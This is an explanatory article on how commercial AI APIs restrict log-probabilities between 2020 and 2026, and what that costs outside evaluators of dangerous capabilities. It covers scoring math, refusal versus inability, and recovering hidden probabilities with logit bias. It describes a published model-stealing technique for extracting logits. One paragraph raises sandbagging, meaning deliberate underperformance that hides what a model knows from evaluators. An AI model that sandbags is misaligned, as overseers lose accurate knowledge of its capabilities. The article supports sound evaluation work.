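# Restricted log-probability access in commercial AI model APIs and its effect on external capability evaluation

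## How log-probability scoring works and what an API can withhold

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send in text and get text back. The company's servers compute all of these probabilities at every step, but commercial APIs return only a few of them, or none.

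Most customers have no use for log-probabilities, but they sometimes matter to external evaluators, the people and organisations outside the developer who test a model before or after its release. These evaluators often want to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Some standard tests read the probabilities directly instead of grading a written reply. The probabilities are also useful because a safety-trained model that declines to answer a dangerous question may still assign the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. How often this happens, and how much evaluators lose when an API withholds the probabilities, are empirical questions.

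### From logits to log-probabilities

The last stage of the model's computation yields one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. It follows that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their own logits: pᵢ / pₖ = exp(zᵢ − zₖ). Raising the logit of some third token shrinks both probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratio alone.

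A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability. A token that is certain to come next has a logprob of 0, a token with a 50% chance has −0.69, and a token with a 1% chance has −4.61. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logs turns that product into a sum.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived developer guide, includes code that asks gpt-4o-mini to sort a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra into one of four categories. The model gave "Art" a logprob of −0.028, or a probability of 97.2%, and "Sports" a logprob of −4.28, or 1.4%. A reader who saw only the word "Art" could not have distinguished this result from a near tie. The guide warns that such a figure measures how certain the classification is, not whether it is right, and this caveat applies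 to everything below.

### Scoring a fixed list of answers

Fixed-option scoring grades a model by the probabilities it gives to a set list of answers, without asking it to write one. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* for a test, now known as MMLU, that covers 57 subjects. Their prompt gave a question with four lettered options and ended with "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer.

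*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the same rule to test for hazardous knowledge. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of about 4,000 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. The model's answer is the option letter with the top logit, which also has the top probability because softmax preserves order.

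Suppose an evaluator asks a safety-tuned model a question of this kind, and the first token of the reply has the following probabilities. The figures are invented.

| First token | Probability | Logprob | Share among the four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (opening a refusal) | 0.97 | −0.03 | |
| Sorry | 0.012 | −4.42 | |
| C | 0.008 | −4.83 | 80% |
| Unfortunately | 0.005 | −5.30 | |
| D | 0.001 | −6.91 | 10% |
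| B | 0.0006 | −7.42 | 6% |
| A | 0.0004 | −7.82 | 4% |
| Many others, each below 0.0004 | 0.003 in total | each below −7.82 | |

The written reply will almost always be a refusal. The four letters together have only 1% of the probability. Dividing each letter's probability by that 1% gives the last column, where C has 80%.

The division is arithmetically valid because of the ratio rule above. C's share among the options equals exp(z_C) divided by the sum of the exponentials for A, B, C and D, so the logit of "I" drops out. If refusal training had only raised the logits of "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", C's share would have stayed at 80%. But training adjusts a very large number of the model's weights at once, so it can also change the logits of A, B, C and D relative to one another.

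Rescaling never changes which option scores highest, but it changes how confident the model looks. C has a probability of 0.8% before rescaling and 80% after. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) collected the 200 most likely first tokens from small open models and rescaled the probabilities of the valid answer letters that appeared among them. Changing the definition of confidence in this way shifted the measured calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) by 0.149 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

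*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) points out that most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line. In OpenAI's guide, the two most likely tokens for one headline both print as "Technology". An evaluator who reads only one variant of "C" may miss much of its probability.

If C is correct, the model in the example has answered one question correctly, but this does not show that it knew the answer. A random guesser would be right one time in four, and a model that favours the letter C would also be right. Evaluators therefore compare the share of correct answers over many questions with the 25% expected from guessing. The standard error of a guesser's score on n questions is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), which is 4.3 percentage points for 100 questions and 1.2 points for the 1,273 questions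 in WMDP's biology part. On the full biology set, a guesser would rarely score above 28%.

Hendrycks and colleagues could see the difference in 2020, when three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU and the largest scored 43.9%. Current models score far above the guessing line. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four models scored 78% to 86% on WMDP's biology questions and 65% to 77% on its chemistry questions. One of them declined to answer 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the others declined none. The 97% in the running example is therefore far from typical of WMDP, but it represents the harder case, in which an evaluator learns nothing from the written answers.

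### Scoring longer answers

Letter scoring only works if the model can handle the lettered format, and weaker models often cannot. The alternative is to score the text of each answer. Gu and colleagues illustrate both methods with a school question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of. For letter scoring, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options A to D, and the evaluator scores each letter. For text scoring, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator scores "basalt", "iron" and the other options as possible continuations.

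Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure as their widely used testing software carries it out. The software joins the prompt x and a candidate answer y and runs the model once over the joined text. At each position in the answer it reads off the logprob of the token that actually stands there, given everything before it, and adds these up:

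log P(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

It does the same for every option, and the option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. One run per option is enough because the model computes its predictions for all positions of an input at once. The model never chooses a token. The *JET* method (2026) scores answers the same way, without sampling or filtering out unlikely tokens, so even an answer the model would almost never write gets an exact score.

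Summing token log-probabilities penalises longer answers. A one-token answer with probability 0.2 scores −1.61, while a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 scores −2.08, so the short answer wins. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −1.61 and −0.69, so the long answer wins even though the model is the same. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) finds that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers, and proposes a rule that starts from an explicit prior over answer lengths.

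A per-token average depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text, so EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* divides by the number of bytes instead. Another correction subtracts the logprob that the same answer receives without the question. This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, but it requires an extra call to the model. *Surface Form Competition* describes a different problem that a version of this correction helps with. "Computer" and "PC" may mean the same thing in context, but the model splits probability between them, so if only one is on the list of options, its score comes out too low. Gu and colleagues tried four rules on 15 open models and found that none was best on every benchmark. Dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 models on one benchmark, and subtracting the question-free logprob was best for all 15 on another.

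The choice between scoring answer letters and scoring answer texts can matter more than any of these corrections. On a set of difficult school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for the model Mistral-7B when they scored texts and 72.4% when they scored letters. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, did worse with letters, scoring 26.6% compared with 38.0% for texts. An evaluator who ran only the lettered version might have concluded that GPT-NeoX-20B was guessing. Evaluators who want to rule out hidden knowledge therefore have reason to use both methods, which they can do only if the API supports them.

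### Degrees of disclosure

What an evaluator can compute depends on which of these numbers the API returns. The table goes from most disclosure to least.

| The API returns | Scoring of option letters | Scoring of answer texts | What the running example yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | Yes | Yes | The shares of all four options |
| Prompt logprobs | Yes, with one call per option | Yes, with one call per option | The shares of all four options |
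| Top-k logprobs | Only for letters on the list | Only if every token of the answer is on the list at its position | With k = 2, no option; with k = 5, C and D; with k = 7, all four |
| The sampled token's logprob | Only when the model writes a letter | Only for an answer the model writes | "I", with −0.03 |
| Text only | No; the evaluator can only count replies | No; the evaluator can only count replies | A refusal |

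Prompt logprobs are log-probabilities for text that the user supplies. They work as well as the full set of logits for fixed-option scoring, because the evaluator needs only the log-probabilities of the listed answers. With chat models, the option has to appear where the model's reply would begin, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the API lets users write only in their own turn, the logprob of "C" there measures how well the model predicts the user's text, not how likely the model is to answer "C".

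Top-k logprobs cover only the k most likely tokens at each position, and the option letters move down that list when a model refuses. Suppose the five most likely tokens start with "I" and "Sorry" and include C, with D in last place. With k = 5, the missing letters A and B can each be no more likely than D, so C is still the most likely option. Such bounds can be fairly informative. With k = 2, the list contains only "I" and "Sorry", so there are no option letters to compare.

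The sampled token's logprob gives an evaluator little information about the other tokens. In the example, it shows that the refusal had a probability of 97%, so the four options share at most 3%, but it doesn't show which option is most likely. An evaluator who receives only text has even less information, and would see an option letter about once in a hundred replies.

Biderman and colleagues observe that many APIs do not return the logprobs that standard benchmarks require. Evaluators must then either rely on the developer's own figures or grade generated text, which adds variation from prompt wording and answer-extraction rules.

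Policy writers sort access more coarsely, into three levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and examine its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, including logprobs and logits. White-box access is full access, including the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) and the ability to retrain it. These levels rank how much of the system an outsider can see, which is a poor guide to what a particular test needs. A helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, counts as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only outputs, but it may be more useful than logprobs to an evaluator whose requests keep being refused.

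### Refusal and inability

A test that counts refusals as errors does not distinguish a model that declines a question from one that cannot answer it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals separately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions from a medical licensing test. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Of its 258 misses, including refusals, 215 were on questions that all three comparison models got right, so difficulty hardly explains them.

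The 96.6% still does not estimate what Fable 5 would have scored on the questions it refused. Basic-science questions made up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, had the same problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 refused more than half of a molecular biology test and scored higher on the rest than the OpenAI model under review, but the two scores are based on different sets of questions.

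Comparing two versions of one model avoids that problem. OpenAI gave SecureBio the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a helpful-only variant, and switched off its separate content filters for the assessment. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate refused one multi-step biosecurity task outright, while the helpful-only variant set a new high score on it. The refusal had concealed the model's ability. This comparison did not use logprobs, and fixed-option scoring could not have produced the result because the task had no list of answers to score.

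Some refusals leave nothing to score, even if the API offers log-probabilities. On a rare-disease test, Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and each time the API returned empty text and a refusal code. They interpret this as a block that acts before the model writes anything. Without a first token, the API has no first-token probabilities to return. The running example therefore concerns learned refusal, where the model itself writes the refusal and the option letters still have some probability.

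A model's refusal to answer a multiple-choice question does not show that it cannot answer. The model assigns probabilities to the options whether or not it goes on to refuse. If the option with the highest probability is correct on far more than 25% of a long series of refused four-option questions, the model has information about the answers that does not appear in its written replies. This holds only if the questions contain no giveaway, such as the correct option always being the longest.

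The argument rests on two assumptions, which matter most when the score is low. The first is that the probabilities a model assigns to the options reflect what it knows. The reversal between letters and texts in Biderman and colleagues' figures is a reason for caution, and so is the growing use of reasoning models, which write a chain of intermediate text before they answer, so their first token is not an answer. The second assumption is that whatever suppresses the written answer leaves the ranking of the options intact. Refusal training might leave it intact. Unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge itself, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, could both lower the correct option's rank as well as suppress the written answer. Li and colleagues note in WMDP that a model may hold more knowledge than can be read from its output logits. A score near 25% could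 therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the knowledge is well hidden, and only experiments on models whose abilities are already known can show how often each occurs.

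## What commercial APIs have exposed from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, anyone with access to OpenAI's API could get GPT-3's log-probability for any text they submitted. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's current Claude models return no log-probabilities, and Google has stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models. Some of the models in between returned them under conditions that changed between versions.

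The evidence for this history is uneven. Anthropic publishes dated release notes. In its guide for each model family, OpenAI gives the current rules but rarely says when or why they changed. Most of the evidence about Google comes from error messages that customers posted on its developer forum. These posts show that a request failed on a particular day, but not whether Google meant it to fail.

### OpenAI's completion and chat models

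OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020. Customers sent text to GPT-3 through an interface called Completions, and the model continued it. They could request log-probabilities, and a setting called echo made the response repeat the prompt before the continuation. With both on, the API also returned log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens. An evaluator could therefore score any answer by submitting it with the question and requesting no new text.

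In October 2023, OpenAI blocked requests that combined echo with log-probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. It still allowed them for its base models, which have no such training. This hindered the study of refusals, because evaluators want to score a model that has learned to refuse, and base models have not. The date comes from accounts by customers, who could only guess at OpenAI's reasons.

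By then most customers were using chat models. OpenAI had released gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 through its chat interface in March 2023 without log-probabilities. In December 2023 it added them for the tokens the model generates, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, a limit it later raised to 20.

The limit of 20 still stands in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the chat interface. The interface has no equivalent of echo, so an evaluator cannot submit a finished answer and have it scored. The other settings that matter for this subject are:

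| Setting | Permitted values | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | −100 to 100 for each chosen token | Adds the number to the token's logit before sampling; the extremes should ban the token or force it |
| Temperature | 0 to 2 | Makes the choice of token more random as it rises |
| top_p | 0 to 1 | Restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold this share of the probability |
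| n | 1 to 128 | Returns this many replies to one request |
| Seed (deprecated) | Any whole number | Asks for repeatable sampling, without a guarantee |

In 2024, researchers used log-probabilities and logit bias together to extract part of a production model. Their work prompted restrictions on combining the two settings, but both are still listed on the page. OpenAI cautions that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, so a given model may support less than the table shows.

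OpenAI is retiring the models with the fullest log-probability access, which are also the oldest. It has announced that it will shut down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026. The reference page lists no shutdown date for GPT-4.1 or the later versions of GPT-4o. After a model is shut down, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a measurement that depended on its log-probabilities.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

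A second withdrawal of log-probabilities came with reasoning models. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, reports that no OpenAI reasoning model since o1-preview (September 2024) has returned them. The customer who started the thread had used log-probabilities to judge how confident gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini were in their answers, and had to stop requesting them after moving to gpt-5-mini.

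One contributor adds that gpt-5-chat, a non-reasoning variant, also returned no log-probabilities. If so, reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The same contributor claims, without evidence, that OpenAI calculates the reported probabilities separately and hides some tokens from them. Customers cannot check this directly because they never see the logits.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error if a request asks for log-probabilities or sets temperature or top_p. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose first dated versions are from November and December 2025, accept all three, but only with reasoning effort set to "none", which turns reasoning off and is the default for GPT-5.2. For customers who want more reasoning, OpenAI instead suggests controls for reasoning depth, reply style and reply length, none of which show an evaluator how probable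 an answer was.

An evaluator of GPT-5.2 therefore had to choose between seeing the probabilities and testing the model at its strongest. A low score with reasoning off would be weak evidence of what the model could work out with reasoning on.

Log-probabilities would also have a different meaning with reasoning on. Suppose the model writes a hidden chain r and then gives the answer y. The overall probability of that answer to question x is

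P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. A log-probability for the visible answer would give only P(y | x, r) for the one chain the model happened to write. If that chain ends by settling on C, the probability of C will be close to 1, whatever the model would have concluded on another attempt. An evaluator would still have to run the question many times, so the ban on log-probabilities during reasoning costs less than the same ban on a model that answers at once.

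In early 2026, customers found that even the permitted requests could fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, the first customer reports that GPT-5.2 had begun to return a server error for a request that had worked a few days earlier, with reasoning effort set to "none" as the rules require. GPT-5.1 still worked. A second customer could not reproduce that failure but found a related one by testing four models:

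| Model | Log-probability of the written token | One most likely token | Two or more most likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Worked | Worked | Worked up to five, the highest number the customer reports |
| GPT-5.2 | Worked | Worked | Server error |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Worked | Worked | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Worked | Worked | Server error |

The failing requests returned code 500, a server error, which suggests a fault. The thread's contributors expect a deliberate refusal to return code 400 or 403 with a message such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A later test in the thread also suggests a fault, because GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 tokens per position while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The reports show that the service was unreliable for a time, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI changed its policy.

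The GPT-6 family keeps the rule from GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top_p from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". The family's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra (the most capable in the guide) and GPT-6.1 Sol, no longer support "none", so they cannot return log-probabilities in any configuration. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support "none", so the rule permits them to return log-probabilities.

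A customer who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol loses log-probability access. OpenAI lists the missing setting among the new models' limitations but gives no reason for it. The guide does not cover logit bias or the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Google's Gemini models

Google sells access to its Gemini models through Vertex AI, which is part of its cloud platform, and the simpler Gemini API, which developers reach via a site called AI Studio. The two have often differed in whether they return log-probabilities.

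The earliest reports concern Gemini 1.5. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer at first found only an average log-probability for the whole reply. An average can't be used for fixed-option scoring, because it covers only the tokens the model wrote and merges them into one number. The customer then found a setting that returned a log-probability for each token of gemini-1.5-flash-002, but after three calls the API reported that the daily limit for such requests had been reached. At three calls a day, one pass through the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP would take more than a year.

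Another customer in the thread tried the setting on four models, including gemini-1.5-flash-002, and received an error that the model did not support log-probabilities. A third used gemini-2.0-flash through OpenAI's library and had no trouble except reaching the quota early. But a reply to Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* stated that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The two accounts may describe different dates or different Google services.

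Access to log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 was also unreliable. Customers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* report that log-probability requests to gemini-2.5-flash that had worked the day before began failing around 24 October, probably in 2025. None had found an announcement. Gemini 2.0 models still returned log-probabilities, and one customer got them from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI. Another customer, who had relied on log-probabilities for almost a year, describes repeated changes in which of the two services returned them and how to request them.

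Vertex AI did not remain a dependable alternative. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer had been requesting the five most likely tokens from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the requests began to return code 400 and a message that the model did not support log-probabilities. Unlike OpenAI's server errors, this response explicitly rejected the setting. A second customer lost access on the same day and soon lost it on Gemini 2.5 too.

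The clearest statement of Google's position is a forum reply from August 2026. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash on both services and receiving no log-probabilities from either. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether Google would restore the feature. The reply said that the behaviour is "WAI" ("working as intended") and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and did not say whether the feature would return.

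According to the reply, the absence is deliberate for Gemini 3, though a forum post is limited evidence. The availability of log-probabilities on Gemini 2.5 remains unclear. The customer in the earlier thread reported losing them on 2.5, but J_Kvt later found that they still worked perfectly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google may have restored the feature, or the two customers may have used different versions. The reply does not cover Gemini 4.

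### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic's current documentation describes no way to obtain log-probabilities. *Create a Message*, the reference for its main interface, lists no setting for log-probabilities or logit bias, and the sample response has no field for them. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) go back to October 2024 and do not mention log-probabilities being added or removed. Claude's API has therefore probably not returned log-probabilities since then. The current documents do not show whether it did so in its first year or two.

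Anthropic also lets customers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the API ignores logit bias and requests for log-probabilities, and always returns the log-probability field empty. A program that adds 100 to the logit of "C" will therefore run without an error, and an evaluator who doesn't know that the API ignored the bias could mistake Claude's ordinary answers for its effect. Each request can return only one reply, so repeated sampling takes a separate request for each sample.

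Unlike log-probabilities, sampling controls were once available, and Anthropic withdrew them in stages. The dates below come from Anthropic.

| Date | Model or software | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | All models | Default top_p falls from 0.999 to 0.99 |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Customers may set temperature or top_p, but not both |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Customers can no longer write the beginning of the reply |
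| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k returns an error |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reasoning is always on; customers cannot write the beginning of the reply |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k returns an error |
| 20 August 2026 | Version 1.0 of the Python library | The three sampling settings disappear from the library's message functions |
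| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoning is always on |
| 7 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sampling settings and a customer-written beginning can each return an error |

The top_k setting limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. It is unrelated to top-k logprobs and does not reveal any probabilities.

For an evaluator, the most valuable of these controls was probably prefill, the option to write the beginning of the model's reply. In an example from Anthropic, the customer asks for the Greek name of the sun, lists three lettered options and starts Claude's reply with "The best answer is (". The next token is then very likely to be a letter. Anthropic's 2025 guide *working with messages* combines prefill with a one-token limit to get a single multiple-choice answer. Prefill also takes the model past the point where it might normally open with "I can't help". An evaluator could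 repeat such a request and count how often each letter appears, without needing log-probabilities. However, the counts would describe the model's behaviour after that particular opening, which may differ from how it ranks the options when it starts the reply itself.

Losing the ability to set temperature matters less for this purpose. On models from Opus 4.7 onwards, temperature is fixed at 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so evaluators can estimate an answer's probability directly from how often it appears across many samples.

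The fixed top_p causes more difficulty because it can prevent unlikely answers from ever being sampled. Anthropic lowered the default to 0.99 in May 2025, saying this would raise answer quality and reduce errors in tool use. Customers could then restore the old value, but models from Opus 4.7 onwards reject any value other than 0.99. In the running example, "I" and "Sorry" hold 98.2% of the probability and C brings the total to 99.0%, so everything less likely than C is excluded. C would appear in about 0.8% of replies, but A, B and D would never appear, however many samples the evaluator drew. With top_p at 0.999, all four letters could appear. If the four letters together held only 0.5%, and likelier words held the rest, a top_p of 0.99 could remove them all.

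Always-on reasoning is a further obstacle because the visible reply follows a chain of text that the evaluator cannot read in full. With Claude Opus 5, customers could switch reasoning off at all but the two highest effort levels. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the removal of that option among the changes that can break existing programs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still has a setting that turns off reasoning before the reply begins. Customers can also still use structured output, which restricts a reply to a format they define. In principle, an evaluator could define a format that permits only the letters A to D, but the API would return the letter without its probability.

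The release notes give no reason for the withdrawal of prefill or the sampling settings, but they do settle a disagreement about what happens when a customer uses one of those settings anyway. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature, top_p and top_k, whereas Anthropic documents an error for any non-default value. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, and it probably removes the settings before it contacts Anthropic, in which case both descriptions are accurate for their own customers. An evaluator using the gateway could set the temperature to 0, receive a normal reply and report a setting that was never applied.

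Anthropic's own pages are also inconsistent on some details. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, states that models released after Opus 4.6 do not accept top_k. Sonnet 4.6 came out twelve days after Opus 4.6, yet a release note from November 2026 describes how changing top_k affects Sonnet 4.6's text. A test request is the safest way to find out what a particular model accepts.

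### Open-weight models and other providers

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The evaluator's own software then calculates every logit at every step. Karmakar and Chatterjee could collect the 200 most likely first tokens because they used open models, whereas OpenAI's chat interface would have returned at most 20. The evaluator can also score any supplied text, change any logit and choose any sampling rule.

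This access is also permanent, because a developer cannot remove a feature from a downloaded copy. A researcher can therefore repeat an experiment years later on the same model. But results from an open model do not show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 ranks the answers to questions it refuses.

DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights for many of their models and also sell access through their own APIs, which can return less than a downloaded copy would reveal. It is not established what log-probability data the hosted APIs of DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI return in December 2026, or what is available for Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. This lack of information is not evidence that they withhold log-probabilities.

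### The position in December 2026

| Models | Log-probabilities | Logit bias and sampling controls | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | No temperature or top_p; logit bias not established | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | For written tokens, with up to 20 alternatives, only at reasoning effort "none" | Temperature and top_p only at effort "none"; logit bias not established | Inference from OpenAI's guide and its chat reference |
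| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | For written tokens, with up to 20 alternatives | Temperature, top_p and logit bias | OpenAI's chat reference |
| Gemini 3 series | None | Not established | Forum reply to J_Kvt |
| Gemini 2.5 series | Conflicting reports | Not established | Customers' forum posts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models | None | No logit bias; temperature and top_p fixed at their defaults | Anthropic's documentation |
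| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | No logit bias; temperature or top_p; prefill | Inference from Anthropic's release notes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, and the hosted APIs of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | Not established | Not established | |
| Open-weight models on the evaluator's own hardware | All, including those for supplied text | All | The evaluator runs the model |

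## Recovering option probabilities with top-k lists and logit bias

When an API returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, an evaluator can still work out bounds on the rest. If the API also accepts a logit bias, which adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling, the evaluator may be able to recover the missing probabilities exactly. OpenAI's API allowed this until March 2024.

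### Bounds from a top-k list

In the running example, a top-5 list includes C and D but not A and B, whose probabilities can each be at most D's 0.001. C's share among the four options is lowest if A and B both reach that limit, and highest if both are 0:

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.001 + 0.002) = 73%

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.001) = 89%

The actual share is 80%. The five listed tokens have a combined probability of 0.996, so A and B together can have at most 0.004. This adds nothing to the other limit here, but it would be the tighter of the two if the list covered more than 99.8% of the probability.

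Letter scoring requires only the most probable option. If the top-k list contains at least one option letter, the highest-ranked one is the most probable option overall, because every missing letter is less probable than those listed. The order of the missing letters remains unknown.

If none of the answer options appears in the top-k list, their ranking remains unknown. Longer lists help, but the options can still be missing when the model is more likely to refuse. If "I", as the first token of a refusal, had a probability of 99.99%, the other 19 tokens on a list of 20 would share at most 0.01%. The least likely of them would then have a probability of at most about 5 in a million, and the option letters could all be below that.

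The ranking can also remain uncertain when an evaluator sums the probabilities of several variants of a letter, such as "C" with and without a leading space. Suppose the list gives C 0.0030 and D 0.0025, and the least likely token on it has probability 0.0010. A variant of D missing from the list could have a probability as high as 0.0010, which would raise D's total to 0.0035 and put it ahead of C.

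If no answer option appears on the top-k list for some questions, the test score is only known as a range. Suppose that at least one option appears for 60 of 100 questions, and that the top option is correct for 45 of those (75%). The score on all 100 is then between 45% and 85%. Assuming that the model also gets 75% of the other 40 right would be risky, because options tend to drop off the list on the questions that the model refuses most firmly.

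### Lifting the options onto the list

Logit bias can bring the missing options onto the list. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describe a method that compares each option with a reference token R, usually the token the model finds most likely. The evaluator adds a bias B to the logit of option i and leaves R alone. The API then reports these two logprobs:

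yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log S

y_R = z_R − log S

Here zᵢ and z_R are the original logits, and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The evaluator doesn't know S, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

This also works if the evaluator adds the same B to several options at once. A top-5 list has room for four options and the reference token, so one request covers a whole four-option question. Adding 10 to the logits of A, B, C and D in the running example gives these results:

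| Token | Reported logprob with the bias | Gap to "I" in the original logits | Original probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.23 | 4.80 | 0.0080 |
| D | −2.31 | 6.88 | 0.0010 |
| B | −2.82 | 7.39 | 0.0006 |
| A | −3.22 | 7.79 | 0.0004 |
| I | −5.43 | 0 | 0.97 |

For C, the gap is −5.43 + 0.23 + 10 = 4.80. The last column also requires the original probability of "I", which a request without bias provides. C's original probability is 0.97 × exp(−4.80), or 0.0080.

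The bias must lift the weakest option above "Sorry", which would otherwise take its place on the list. For A, the bias must exceed ln(0.012 / 0.0004), or about 3.4. A much larger bias gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but it makes the reference token's logprob very low. With B = 100, the API would report a logprob of about −95 for "I", and the result would depend on how finely the API rounds that value.

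Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, reached the same method independently. They write it in terms of probabilities, with a prime for values under the bias:

pᵢ = exp(log pᵢ′ − B − log p_R′ + log p_R)

They first derived a formula that needs no reference token and so recovers five tokens per request instead of four:

pᵢ = pᵢ′ / (exp(B) − exp(B) × Σⱼ pⱼ′ + Σⱼ pⱼ′)

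The sums run over the biased tokens. This formula is correct but numerically unstable. With B = 100 in the running example, the combined probability of the four biased letters is about 4 × 10⁻⁴² below 1, a difference too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. If the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1, the denominator also becomes 1, and the formula gives C a probability of 80% instead of 0.8%. The version with a reference token avoids this problem.

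Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. Anyone combining many requests therefore has to work out which copy produced each response. The researchers did this by leaving a second token unbiased and using its gap to the reference token to identify the copy. This matters less to an evaluator with four options, because all the gaps come from a single response.

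### True and relative probabilities

It is tempting to add 100 to every option and treat the reported values as the model's probabilities. They are only relative probabilities. If the options together have an original probability of s, the reported probability of option i is

pᵢ exp(B) / (s exp(B) + 1 − s)

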